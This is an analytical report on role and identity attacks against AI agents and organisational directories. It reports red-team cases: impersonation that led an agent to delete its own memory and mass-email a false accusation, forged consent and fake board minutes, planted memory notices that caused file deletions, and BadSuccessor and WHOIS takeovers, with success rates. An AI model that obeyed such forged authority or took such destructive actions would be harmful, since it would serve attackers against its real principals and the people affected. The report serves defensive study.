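In the study's eighth case, a researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused them, and said they should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name does not change the user ID behind it. Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

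The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash didn't have access there to the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person. It concluded from the display name and tone that it was talking to its owner, and didn't check further. When the researcher asked for a system shutdown, Ash began to prepare one. It then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of its interactions with people. The researcher also got Ash to change its own name and reassign administrative access by giving it new instructions.

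In the shared channel, Ash could compare the ID with the one it had just refused, but in the private channel it apparently had nothing to compare it with, because it knew its owner only by name. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. They call this a partial remedy because it works only within Discord. An agent that also takes orders by email and through other services needs a stable identifier on each, and some may not offer one.

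An ID stored in Ash's instruction files would last only until someone persuaded Ash to change it, because Ash could edit those files. The company or owner would have to keep the ID where Ash can read but not overwrite it. A stored ID also makes the agent occupant-tracking, so if Chris hands Ash over to a colleague, somebody has to replace the ID, and whoever can do that can choose the next owner.

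After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris. The researcher told Ash that a named person was planning serious violence and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on a social network for agents. Within minutes, other participants were asking what the message was about. These single episodes show that such an attack can succeed, but not how often it would.

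### Forged consent

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) describes simulations in which one agent holds private information about a person and another tries to get it. In one scenario, an agent playing a lawyer's client tells the lawyer's agent what crimes the client is accused of. The agent of the lawyer's pen pal then asks for the details by email.

Zhang and Yang had a language model study the transcripts and rewrite the attacker's instructions until more information leaked, then rewrite the defender's instructions until less leaked. They scored each conversation by "leak velocity", which is 100% if the defender reveals every sensitive item in its first action, lower if the items leak later, and zero if nothing leaks. In their basic tests, the share of conversations with any leak was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leak velocity.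 The results below are averages over five scenarios, with GPT-4.1-mini playing every part.

| What the attacker does | What the defender's instructions require | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | High privacy standards, in general terms | 3.4% |
| Says that the client has consented and that the matter is urgent | High privacy standards, in general terms | 76.0% |
| Says that the client has consented and that the matter is urgent | Explicit confirmation from the client | 2.5% |
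| Writes as the client to give consent, then asks | Explicit confirmation from the client | 42.2% |
| Writes as the client to give consent, then asks | A reply from the client's authenticated account | 7.1% |

The defender had orders to get the client's confirmation, but it accepted a forged consent that the attacker had sent from its own account while claiming to be the client. Zhang and Yang write that such a crude trick would never work on people. They did not test any people, though, and Fideuram's chairman believed he was hearing from his chief executive even though he did not recognise the number.

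The best defence specified what counts as proof. It required the defender to ignore forwarded consent, write to the client directly, and wait for a reply from the client's own account. Zhang and Yang also tried a much weaker defence, in which instructions written by a language model told the defender to verify each requester's identity and "role-based need" for the information. With these instructions, leak velocity was 1.4% against direct requests but rose to 46.3% once the attacker had adapted.

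At first, the strict defence cut the share of helpful actions from 93.4% to 31.2% when the other party only wanted to chat. Adding one sentence that told the agent to deal promptly with anything unrelated to sensitive information raised the share to 96.2% without weakening the protection.

How well the defence worked also depended on the model. Nothing leaked under the strict instructions when the larger GPT-4.1 was the defender, but they barely helped the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, whose leak velocity was 16.1%, compared with 17.1% under the simpler rule about confirmation. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such detailed instructions reliably. Letting a model reason for longer rarely helped either, because its reasoning tended to start with the claim that it had consent.

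These models are old by now, but a small live test used a newer one, GPT-5.1, working in a web browser with a real Outlook account. It treated an impostor's message as valid consent to reveal a mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials and flagged the message as suspicious in the other two.

The simulations also left out two situations that matter in a company. The client never answered, so the strict defence was never tested on a real reply that was late, vague or partial. The attacker never controlled the client's account, whereas Barracuda's testers controlled the chief executive's.

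### A test that the model sets itself

Someone who claims a role may also offer to prove it by answering questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to be a developer of each of five chat assistants. All five replied that they could not verify this. The user then asked each assistant to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the answers.

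Claude refused, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked some questions but said that good answers would show knowledge without proving identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 each wrote a technical test, marked detailed answers as convincing, and declared the user verified. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer. The user's answers combined public documentation with general engineering knowledge, and none of the assistants could check a claim about, say, an undisclosed dataset.

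The test failed because the assistant wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and graded the replies. Harder questions would not help, since a correct answer shows only that the person knows it. A company's agent would have the same problem if it quizzed a supposed CFO about last quarter's cash position.

Abbas and Xu found no sign that the verdict gave the user more access. Qwen and Mistral said it changed nothing about their tools or restrictions, and Llama still refused to give out server names and passwords. But the evidence for Qwen and Mistral is their own statements, because the experiment gave them no privileged tools to misuse. Abbas and Xu also do not say how many times they repeated each conversation, so their results show that each response is possible but give little indication of how common it is.

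### A false notice in memory

In Leong's main test, the attacker plants a false notice in the memory of an agent that manages files, without ever speaking to the agent. The notice claims high authority and orders the agent to delete a project directory that another note in its memory says to preserve. The agent's standing instructions tell it to consult its memory and don't forbid deletion. Leong counted how often the agent called a simulated deletion tool.

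The test used the same notice at least 150 times per condition on 46 endpoints, 45 of which gave usable results. An endpoint is a model that a service offers under a certain name, and Leong could not confirm which version was answering. When the notice included a false claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim, GPT-4.1-mini never did so, but GPT-5.1 did in 36% of trials and Gemini in 62%, so the claim explains only part of the behaviour of those two models. Anthropic's models never deleted anything in over 2,400 trials with an explicit claim of authority. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything either.

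Some models that had never complied did so when the wording changed. GPT-5.5 ignored a notice full of conspicuous signs of authority, but in 84% of trials it obeyed a calm request that claimed no authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four alternative versions. The fourth listed the deletion among routine tasks, and the model carried it out in 69.3% of trials, the only such failure that Leong found among Anthropic's models.

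A follow-up with ten endpoints casts doubt on whether the main test measured deference to authority. Leong planted a casual request from a colleague who claimed no special role and said the directory held old scratch files. Nothing in memory said to keep them. All ten endpoints obeyed, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, and six obeyed more often than they had obeyed a forged notice. Those models seem prone to act on almost anything reasonable they find in memory.

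A smaller experiment isolates the claim of authority better. The standing instructions now gave the agent read-only access, the user asked for a deletion every time, and only the memory note varied. A note saying that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised led to a deletion in 53 of 150 trials, while a note of the same length giving a practical reason led to none. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none. So a false claim about permissions can override a stated restriction, at least in one older model.

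A rate measured with a single notice does not show how vulnerable a model is in general. Leong tried 50 other wordings on 29 endpoints, and the average rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on what counted as a deletion. The 1.21% figure uses the strictest rule, which Leong fixed in advance. It excludes orders to delete the folder containing the protected directory, although on a real disk such an order would probably destroy the directory too. The 12.9% figure includes those orders, but Leong chose that rule after seeing the data. The 20.2% figure counts every deletion call, whatever its target.

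None of these figures predicts how a particular company's agent would behave, because the standing instructions, the layout of the messages and the date all affected the results. Leong works alone and has released no data with the October 2026 version of the study, which corrects the headline results of an earlier version. Nobody has independently replicated the figures.

### How a stored claim comes to read like a record

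Suppose someone emails the payments agent in March, saying he is Lee's deputy and will approve invoices while Lee is away. At the end of the session, the agent saves the summary "Lee's deputy approves invoices." In June, a new session loads that note with the rest of the agent's memory. The note omits the sender's address, the channel and the fact that nobody checked the claim, so the agent has saved an unverified claim as its own record of the role.

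Abbas and Xu describe the same path for the verdicts in their experiment, though they did not observe it. If an application saved "role: developer, status: verified" to memory, a later session could treat the label as established, even though only the model had ever issued it. They propose storing each role with its value, issuer, strength of evidence and expiry time. The model must not be able to write or upgrade the issuer and evidence fields, because it could then mark its own guesses as verified.

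Ash's memory failed in a slightly different way. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a table of supposedly banned members. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including members of the research team. Ash had agreed to an earlier version of the rules but followed whatever text the link led to. Even a correct note of who issued the rules would not have helped unless it also covered the current text.

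### What developers tell their models

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be suspicious of claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. The second rule suits role claims fairly well, since an impostor who gets an agent to hold a payment usually does less damage than one who gets it to pay. When another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved the action. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other information and be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency.

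OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. A user who claims to be the developer therefore still has only a user's authority. In the 2025 versions, instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool results have no authority by default.

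Like the constitution, the Model Spec ties authority largely to the channel, so an agent can't learn from either document who the CFO is. Both also describe intended behavior that training may not produce. GPT-5.1 received Leong's planted notice through its memory and obeyed it every time, though its standing instructions to consult that memory may have given the notice some authority.

### Whether a model's judgement can be the boundary

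Leong and Abbas and Xu both argue that software outside the model must decide who is authorised to do what. The main reason is that an agent with only emails to go on cannot tell Lee on the first morning from an impostor who writes the same words. A more capable model will catch more clumsy forgeries, but it still cannot distinguish identical emails, so the argument does not depend on any failure rate.

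In experiments, Leong told models to look for false claims of authority before acting. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one version of this instruction, but in all 150 with a longer version that told it to continue with the user's request afterwards. A company could easily write the second version and believe it had a safeguard.

The instruction also made some models too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed distrust of a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. But the models' mistake was mostly to believe the claim, and they rarely acted against their own stated doubts. According to one of the AI judges Leong used to read the responses, models that called the notice a forgery still went ahead with the deletion in 18 of 2,476 cases, while those that accepted it did so in 449 of 456.

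Leong also built and tested a check that runs outside the model. Software verified a signature on every memory record before the model saw it, and checked each deletion against a permit that covered a single directory. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, and the agents removed no file outside the permitted directory in 1,350 trials. Such checks follow fixed rules, so the results mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. A payments system could similarly refuse any transfer without an approval from the account registered to the CFO, regardless of whom the agent had accepted as CFO.

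Fixed rules also have limits. When a properly signed record carried an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted directory, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials. The software could confirm that the permit covered the action, but not that anyone entitled to request it wanted it. In another of Leong's tests, the strictest setting stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

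The best argument for relying on a model's judgement is that rules leave many office decisions uncovered, and the model still has to make them. A payment check doesn't determine whether "fine, go ahead" approves one invoice or the whole batch, whether an outside adviser may see the cash report, or whom to ask when the CFO's post is vacant. Most companies would not require a permit for every email, yet one email is enough to leak the report. Good judgement also makes a measurable difference. Claude and ChatGPT declined to authenticate a stranger, while three other assistants did so. Zhang and Yang's strict defence was only a written instruction, and GPT-4.1 followed it much better than GPT-4.1-nano did.

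This reply shows that companies should care how well a model judges role claims, but not that they should let a payment depend on that judgement when software could check the approval. The external check will usually look up the CFO's registered account in the directory, so an attacker who cannot pass this check just by claiming to be the CFO has a reason to change the directory entry.

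## Tampering with the directory that says who holds a role

An agent that trusts a directory to say who holds a role will serve whomever the directory lists, even if the board chose someone else. Anyone who can edit the directory can therefore in effect appoint people to roles. So can anyone who can edit the agent's memory, if it looks up roles there. An attacker would have to deceive several directors to win a real appointment, but may need to deceive only one help-desk worker to gain access to the directory.

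### What a directory holds, and who can change it

An identity directory holds an entry for each account in an organisation, with fields such as the person's name, job title, email address and telephone number. Other software uses it to look up who someone is and what they may do. In many organisations, an HR system feeds the directory. For example, when HR records that Lee starts as CFO on Monday, a synchronisation program creates Lee's account, fills in the title and adds Lee to the finance groups. A false entry in the HR system reaches the directory the same way and looks like any other entry.

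People other than the directory's administrators can therefore change a role record. HR staff can change titles, help-desk staff can often change telephone numbers, and employees can usually edit some of their own details. Each permission is sensible by itself, and few companies would see it as the power to choose who receives the cash report.

The names, titles and email addresses in a directory can change. The directory also gives each account a permanent identifier, a number or string that stays the same when the person changes her name and that the software never reassigns. The Discord user ID that exposed the false "Chris" was one of these identifiers.

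But a permanent identifier shows only that an account is the same one as before. If an attacker puts his own account into the CFO's entry, the agent finds a valid identifier there. If he instead changes the telephone number in Lee's entry, Lee's identifier stays the same. The agent can at least compare this Friday's identifier with last Friday's. A difference means either the company has a new CFO or someone has tampered with the entry, and either way the agent has reason to check before it sends anything.

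### The right person with the wrong contact details

An attacker can leave the occupant's name in place and change only how to reach or pay that person. Microsoft describes how a criminal group it tracks as Storm-2657 diverted salaries this way at American universities in 2025. The attackers used phishing messages to get into employees' email accounts, then logged in to the universities' HR software as those employees and replaced the employees' bank details. They had set the mailboxes to delete or hide the HR software's warnings about the changes. They also registered their own phone numbers for login checks, so that later confirmation requests would go to them.

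Microsoft counted 11 compromised accounts at three universities from March 2025. The attackers used those accounts to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Microsoft gives no figure for the salaries they diverted. It blames missing or weak multi-factor authentication and found no flaw in the HR software. Payroll had the right employee and salary but the wrong bank account, so checking that the employee still held her job would not have exposed the theft.

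This kind of tampering also weakens the main defence against impersonation, which is to call a number already on file. An attacker who can edit the directory can replace that number with their own, so the agent calls the attacker. A company can partly protect itself by keeping the old contact details for a while and sending a warning to them whenever someone enters new ones. At the universities this might have failed, because the attackers also controlled the old mailbox, so the warning would have had to go by some route other than email.

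In a similar attack in 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had assigned the assistant to help users who were locked out of their accounts. Meta reported to Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May.

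Accounts of the cause differ. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, described a video in which an attacker told the assistant to link someone's account to a new email address. The assistant then sent a password reset code to that address. Meta wrote in a letter to Maine, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the system had sent a reset link to the email address supplied by the requester without checking that it matched the one on the account. Meta blamed a bug in a "separate code path" and wrote that the support tool had worked as intended.

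In the first version, the attacker changed the record and the system followed it, whereas Meta says the record stayed correct and the system failed to check it. Meta has an interest in describing its assistant as sound. If Meta is right, nobody tampered with anything before the password reset, and the missing safeguard was a comparison of two addresses, which software could make without a language model's judgement. A more cautious assistant might have refused some of the attackers, but it would also have had to recognise the real owners.

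According to Meta's letter, the attackers could log in only if the account's owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. This is also the account in a correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), according to which attackers could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not take them over. The extra login check worked because it did not depend on where the reset link went. It gave less protection at the universities, where the attackers captured login codes and then registered their own phones.

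The figure of 20,225 may be too high. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and whose accounts someone had probably then entered. In some cases, the owner may have been the one who logged in. The starting date is also uncertain, since Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, Meta disabled the assistant, removed the code that let it reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots.

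### Groups that fill themselves

An attacker who wants a role's authority, not just its occupant's mail or money, has to get the wrong person into the role record. One way is through groups. A company can choose the members of its payment-approval group by hand, or write a rule that admits everyone whose title is "chief financial officer". The rule saves work and admits Lee on Lee's first morning, so it suits a role-tracking agent.

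The rule also lets anyone who can edit titles grant the power to approve payments, even though whoever gave them that access, perhaps years earlier, did not intend this. A company can limit the risk by basing such rules only on fields that very few people can edit, or by adding people to the payments group by hand, which is practical because the group is small and rarely changes.

### False directors on the company register

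People outside a company often check who runs it in a public register, such as the one Companies House keeps in Britain. A false filing there does not make anyone a director, but a supplier's AI agent that relied on the register would take orders from the false director. Which?, a consumer organisation, described people who found themselves registered as directors of companies they had never heard of. Fraudsters can use such companies to obtain loans and government grants.

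Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing directors must confirm that they have done so when their company files its next annual statement. Acting as a director without verification is unlawful, according to Companies House (2025). Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that the registrar sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance by May 2026, equivalent to almost a fifth of the companies on the register. Companies House has postponed the same check for people who file documents until November 2026 at the earliest, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's guide, *Identity verification*.

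These checks should make it harder to register a stranger as a director without his knowledge, but they do not establish that the company appointed the person registered. If Lee verifies her identity, the registrar knows that she is a real person called Lee, but not what the board decided. A fraudster could still get a false director past the check by using his own name or paying a willing stand-in, though investigators would have a better chance of finding him.

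A user normally needs a company's authentication code to file changes for it, according to ICAS's *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue*. Companies House's *WebFiling issue* (2026) says that a system update on 11 October 2025 introduced a defect in the online filing service that let users bypass this requirement. Until Companies House closed the service on 13 March 2026, a logged-in user who performed a particular sequence of actions could see another company's private details and file documents in its name, including changes of director. Neidle's *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (2026) made the flaw public the same day and warned that it exposed all of the roughly five million registered companies.

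At first the registrar had no reports of misuse. By April its investigation had found "a very small number" of cases of unauthorised access or attempted changes, which it believed were linked. It did not say whether any involved directors. The defect did not let anyone alter documents already on file, so a company can spot a document it never sent by comparing its filing history with its own records.

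Companies House also recommends its free email alerts, which go to anyone who follows a company whenever a document appears on its public file. A company that wants to catch a false director early should probably have several people receive them. The registrar emailed its warning about the defect to each company's registered email address, but the defect let a user file changes to any information, so an attacker might have replaced that address first and received the warning.

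### A claim to succeed another account

Directories also record when one account replaces another, and one widely used product accepted false records of this. Many organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory to control who can log in to which systems. With Windows Server 2025, Microsoft introduced a type of account for software services that can replace an older account and take over its permissions, so that the service keeps running. *BadSuccessor* (Gordon, 2025), a report for the security company Akamai, showed that the directory relied on the new account's own record of which account it had replaced, without checking that record.

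As far as Gordon could tell, only the most senior administrators could start a genuine handover. But anyone who controlled one of the new accounts could edit its record to name a predecessor, and the directory then treated the handover as complete. The attacker did not have to change the predecessor's account or have any rights over it, even if it belonged to a senior administrator. In 91% of the environments Akamai examined, some users who were not senior administrators had the permissions the attack required. Companies grant these permissions fairly freely because they look harmless.

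Permanent identifiers did not prevent this attack, because the identifiers were all genuine and only the claim that one account had succeeded another was false. When an account logs in, Active Directory issues a ticket with the identifiers of the account and its groups, which other systems use to decide what the account may do. For a supposed successor, Active Directory also added the predecessor's identifiers to the ticket.

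Microsoft rated the problem as moderate because an attacker would already need particular permissions. Gordon disagreed because those permissions were so common and the attack gave control of the whole directory. As of 2 June 2025, about two weeks after Gordon published the method, Tenable, another security company, knew of no real attacks that used it.

Microsoft released a fix in August. Gordon (2025), in *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, tested it and found that an attacker could still write a one-sided claim into the directory, but that the login service no longer acted on it unless the older account's record also named the new one. An attacker can still link the two records, but only with control of both.

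A company could apply the same rule to people, so that the directory would treat Lee as CFO only if Dana's entry also showed that her term had ended and that Lee had replaced her. Someone else would update Dana's entry, so the rule would still work if the company had dismissed her and she refused to cooperate. The rule helps only if different people control the two entries. If a single HR clerk can edit both, an attacker with the clerk's password can change both.

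### Control of the directory itself

An attacker who answers lookups in the directory's place does not need to change any entry. WHOIS is a public lookup service that shows who registered an internet domain. Each domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server, whose address lookup software has to know. Developers often write that address into their programs and don't update it. The .mobi registry moved its server to a new address some years ago, and the old address's domain expired in December 2023.

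watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) tells how the security company bought the expired domain for $20 and set up a server that named watchTowr as the owner of every domain anyone looked up. From 30 August to 4 September 2024, more than 135,000 systems sent it about 2.5 million queries. They included government mail servers and well-known security tools. Domain Incite, which covers the domain business, noted that even a company belonging to .mobi's own operator was still querying the old address.

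Some certificate authorities were also querying it. These companies issue the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Before issuing one, several of them would look up the domain in WHOIS and email a confirmation link to the contact listed there. GlobalSign's system offered watchTowr's address as a valid contact for microsoft.mobi. The researchers stopped there without obtaining a certificate. Entrust, another authority, was using the correct server.

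The true entry for microsoft.mobi was accurate throughout. GlobalSign had treated the directory much as an occupant-tracking agent treats Dana. It had found the right address once, kept using it, and missed the change. In the company's incident report, *GlobalSign*, Bonjean (2024) says that the company kept its own list of servers and had no process for updating it when the official list changed. GlobalSign learned of the problem only when a journalist asked for comment.

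GlobalSign found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates, but its list was also out of date for other endings. It corrected the list and then switched off automated WHOIS checks altogether. It had concluded that the official list was not reliable enough either, because the body that publishes it cannot make registries keep their entries current. Over the next two days GlobalSign revoked 264 certificates across 14 endings, since it could no longer rely on the checks behind them. In some cases it had reused an earlier check for a later certificate, so a single lookup on the wrong server could support several certificates.

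The rest of the industry followed with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC080v3* (2024), a vote by certificate authorities and browser makers. From 15 January 2025, it barred authorities from relying on a stored WHOIS server address more than 48 hours old. From 15 July 2025, they could no longer issue certificates based on a WHOIS contact or reuse earlier checks of that kind. The Forum's *Ballot SC-090* (2025) phases out the remaining telephone checks by March 2027 and the remaining email checks by March 2028. Its sponsors argued that someone who can read a domain's mail does not necessarily control the domain. Applicants will have to show control more directly, for example by publishing a given value in the domain's settings.

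A company can apply the 48-hour limit to its agents almost unchanged by having them refresh the directory's address from a source the company controls. Switching to direct proof suits agents less well, because a certificate is more or less supposed to confirm control of a domain, whereas controlling the CFO's account does not make someone CFO. An agent that requires a login instead of an email gets better evidence of who controls the account, but no evidence that this person was appointed CFO.

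### What each attack needs, and who could notice

| Case | What the attacker needed | What was false | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| University payroll | An employee's login | Bank details in an otherwise correct entry | The employee, when her salary fails to arrive |
| Instagram accounts | A request to the assistant, and an account without two-factor authentication | The address for the reset link | The owner, on losing access |
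| Groups based on titles | Permission to edit a title | Who belongs to the group | Anyone who reviews the group's members |
| UK filing defect | A login to the filing service and knowledge of the defect | Potentially, who the directors are | The company, if it watches its own filings |
| BadSuccessor | Control of one new service account | Which account it had replaced | An administrator who monitors such links |
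| .mobi | $20, and software that still used the old address | Potentially, every answer from the server | Anyone who compares his list of servers with the official one |

The attacks with the widest reach did not need the most privileged access. A stolen login at a university exposed one person's salary, while a $20 purchase let watchTowr answer queries about every .mobi domain from anyone who still used the old server. The second attack depended on people failing to update the server address, and a company can prevent it by keeping its agent's directory address current.

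People notice tampering fastest when it takes something from them. An employee will notice a missing salary within a month, but a real CFO loses nothing when the directory gains a second one, so the company has to check for additions deliberately. For instance, someone who cannot edit the payments group could review its members. Microsoft notes that in the payroll thefts, the rule that hid the warnings appeared in the email logs and the new bank details in the HR logs, so only someone who compared the two could see the whole attack. An agent with access to just one of those systems would have seen a routine update.

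The evidence of actual harm is also uneven. Criminals carried out the payroll and Instagram attacks against real victims, and in both they changed where money or a reset link went, not who held a role. Researchers demonstrated BadSuccessor and the .mobi takeover, and the UK registrar found only a few linked incidents. The difference could be partly because a false bank account is discovered when someone goes unpaid, while a false role can go unnoticed. Even so, a company that closely guards its list of officers but lets a single login change an officer's phone number or bank account is still vulnerable to the method criminals are known to use.

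## Appointments engineered to put an attacker in a role

A company with a perfectly secure directory can still list an attacker as CFO if he has deceived or pressured the board into appointing him. Such an engineered appointment differs from a forged one, in which an attacker fakes evidence of an appointment that never took place.

Suppose the payments agent receives a board minute that names Lee as CFO, and asks the company secretary whether it is genuine. If someone forged the minute, the secretary will find no such decision in the board's records, and the attack will probably fail. But if Lee got the job by inventing her previous career, the secretary and every director will confirm the minute. The directory will also correctly list her as CFO, so further checks of this kind will only make the agent more confident.

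The line between an ordinary appointment and an engineered one is hard to draw exactly, since plenty of honest candidates exaggerate their achievements and ask friends to recommend them. A forged appointment is easier to tell from a real one, because who had the power to fill the role and whether they filled it are questions of fact. AI shopkeepers got these questions wrong in two experiments.

### A vote on a name

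Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For this phase, Anthropic and its partner, the startup Andon Labs, gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent with the title of chief executive. The chief executive set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers.

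Staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that staff had elected Mihir to the post. The people overseeing the experiment had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had intended for the job.

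Accounts differ on how far this went. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, an employee convinced Claudius that "Big Mihir" was the newly elected manager, and Claudius took control away from Cash. In Anthropic's account, the employee made a false claim about votes for a name, and Claudius introduced the idea of an election. Anthropic writes both that it had installed the AI chief executive and that the overseers had "lined up" Cash for the role, so it is unclear whether Cash had started work. Anthropic mentions no orders from Mihir.

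Claudius created a false role record for Mihir by misreading a real vote, in which employees were choosing a name. Nobody had appointed Mihir or forged evidence of an appointment. The overseers, not Claudius, had the power to choose the chief executive, and they chose Cash.

The same lie could have produced an engineered appointment under slightly different rules. If the overseers had let staff elect the chief executive and asked Claudius to count the votes, Claudius would have followed the real procedure but declared a winner using votes that one person reported for a whole department. An agent that counts votes should accept each vote only from the person casting it.

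Claudius also tried to appoint someone itself. When an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. It backed down after another colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. If the employee had accepted, he would have had a genuine message from Claudius as evidence of an appointment it had no power to make. A company that gives an agent access to its HR software should therefore limit which roles the agent can fill, and enforce the limit in the software.

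### Forged minutes in a newsroom

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a similar shop at the Wall Street Journal in November 2025. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how nearly 70 journalists spent three weeks trying to outwit it. The first version of Claudius gave away almost all of its stock. A newer version followed, with Cash as its chief executive, and for a while it rejected price cuts and special requests.

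Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, showed Claudius a document that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She also posted fake board minutes that named people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

Both agents were suspicious at first. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated and were probably an attempt to usurp its authority. Cash replied that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and told Claudius to demand that Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting. But after they discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything in the shop was free again.

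Only Anthropic and Andon Labs had the power to suspend Cash, and neither had done so. The board did not exist, so the minutes were false evidence of both the directors' appointments and the decision they had supposedly made. Asking Andon Labs, which had built and installed the system, would have revealed that the minutes were false.

Cash proposed a much weaker check. Long, who had posted the minutes, had to produce a witness, and the four acceptable witnesses were apparently people the minutes named as directors. One was called Rob, possibly Rob Barry, the newsroom's director of data journalism, who had already used an invented company rule to make the earlier version of Claudius stop charging. An agent should choose its witnesses from a list that existed before the suspicious document arrived.

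Nobody has established why Cash gave in. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents lost track of their goals and limits because they had accumulated so much text from instructions and past conversations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. Sharing a model with Claudius may also have contributed. In its own shop, Anthropic found that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which made Cash's agreement less useful than an independent opinion.

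In Leong's tests, models that called a planted notice a forgery rarely obeyed it, but these two agents recognised a forgery and then talked themselves into accepting it. This is only one case, but it suggests a company should not leave a suspected forgery open to further discussion. Its software could mark the change as disputed and keep the old arrangement until one of the previously listed people confirms the new one.

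Long only needed to remove Cash, the agent whose approval she would otherwise have needed, so the minutes did not put an attacker in Cash's place. If a role is vacant or its occupant is suspended, an agent should treat anything that needs that role's approval as unapproved, so that an attacker gains nothing by removing the approver.

### XZ Utils: a real appointment after a campaign of pressure

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* explains that for years the project had a single maintainer, Lasse Collin, who worked on it in his own time. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program and publishes new versions.

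Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's contributions. A "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested he hand over part of the work.

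At the end of June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By November the project's documentation named both men as maintainers. Tan added changes to the program directly on 30 December and published a first release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in a new version. The backdoor would have let an attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered it and made it public on 29 March. By then it had reached several test versions of Linux, as well as openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. LWN judged soon afterwards that apparently nobody had exploited it yet.

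Collin had the power to appoint a co-maintainer, and he appointed Tan. Anyone who checked the documentation or the project's membership list would have found that Tan really was a co-maintainer. The attacker hid Tan's purpose, and the supporters were very probably fake. Many of their email addresses have turned up nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the attacker likely invented them to put pressure on Collin.

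It is unclear how much the pressure contributed to Tan's appointment. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May 2022, when Kumar had sent only one of the complaints that Cox lists. By then Tan had been doing useful work for over six months, and Collin was short of time. Collin might have given Tan the role without the complaints, though perhaps later, which suggests that an attacker who does useful work for long enough may not need fake supporters.

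The appointment also led to others. Tan redirected reports from Google's automated bug-finding service and later moved the project's website to a place Tan controlled. Nine days before the discovery became public, Collin asked the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to list Tan as a maintainer of their XZ code too. Each of these changes was genuine and would have made Tan look more trustworthy to someone checking the records.

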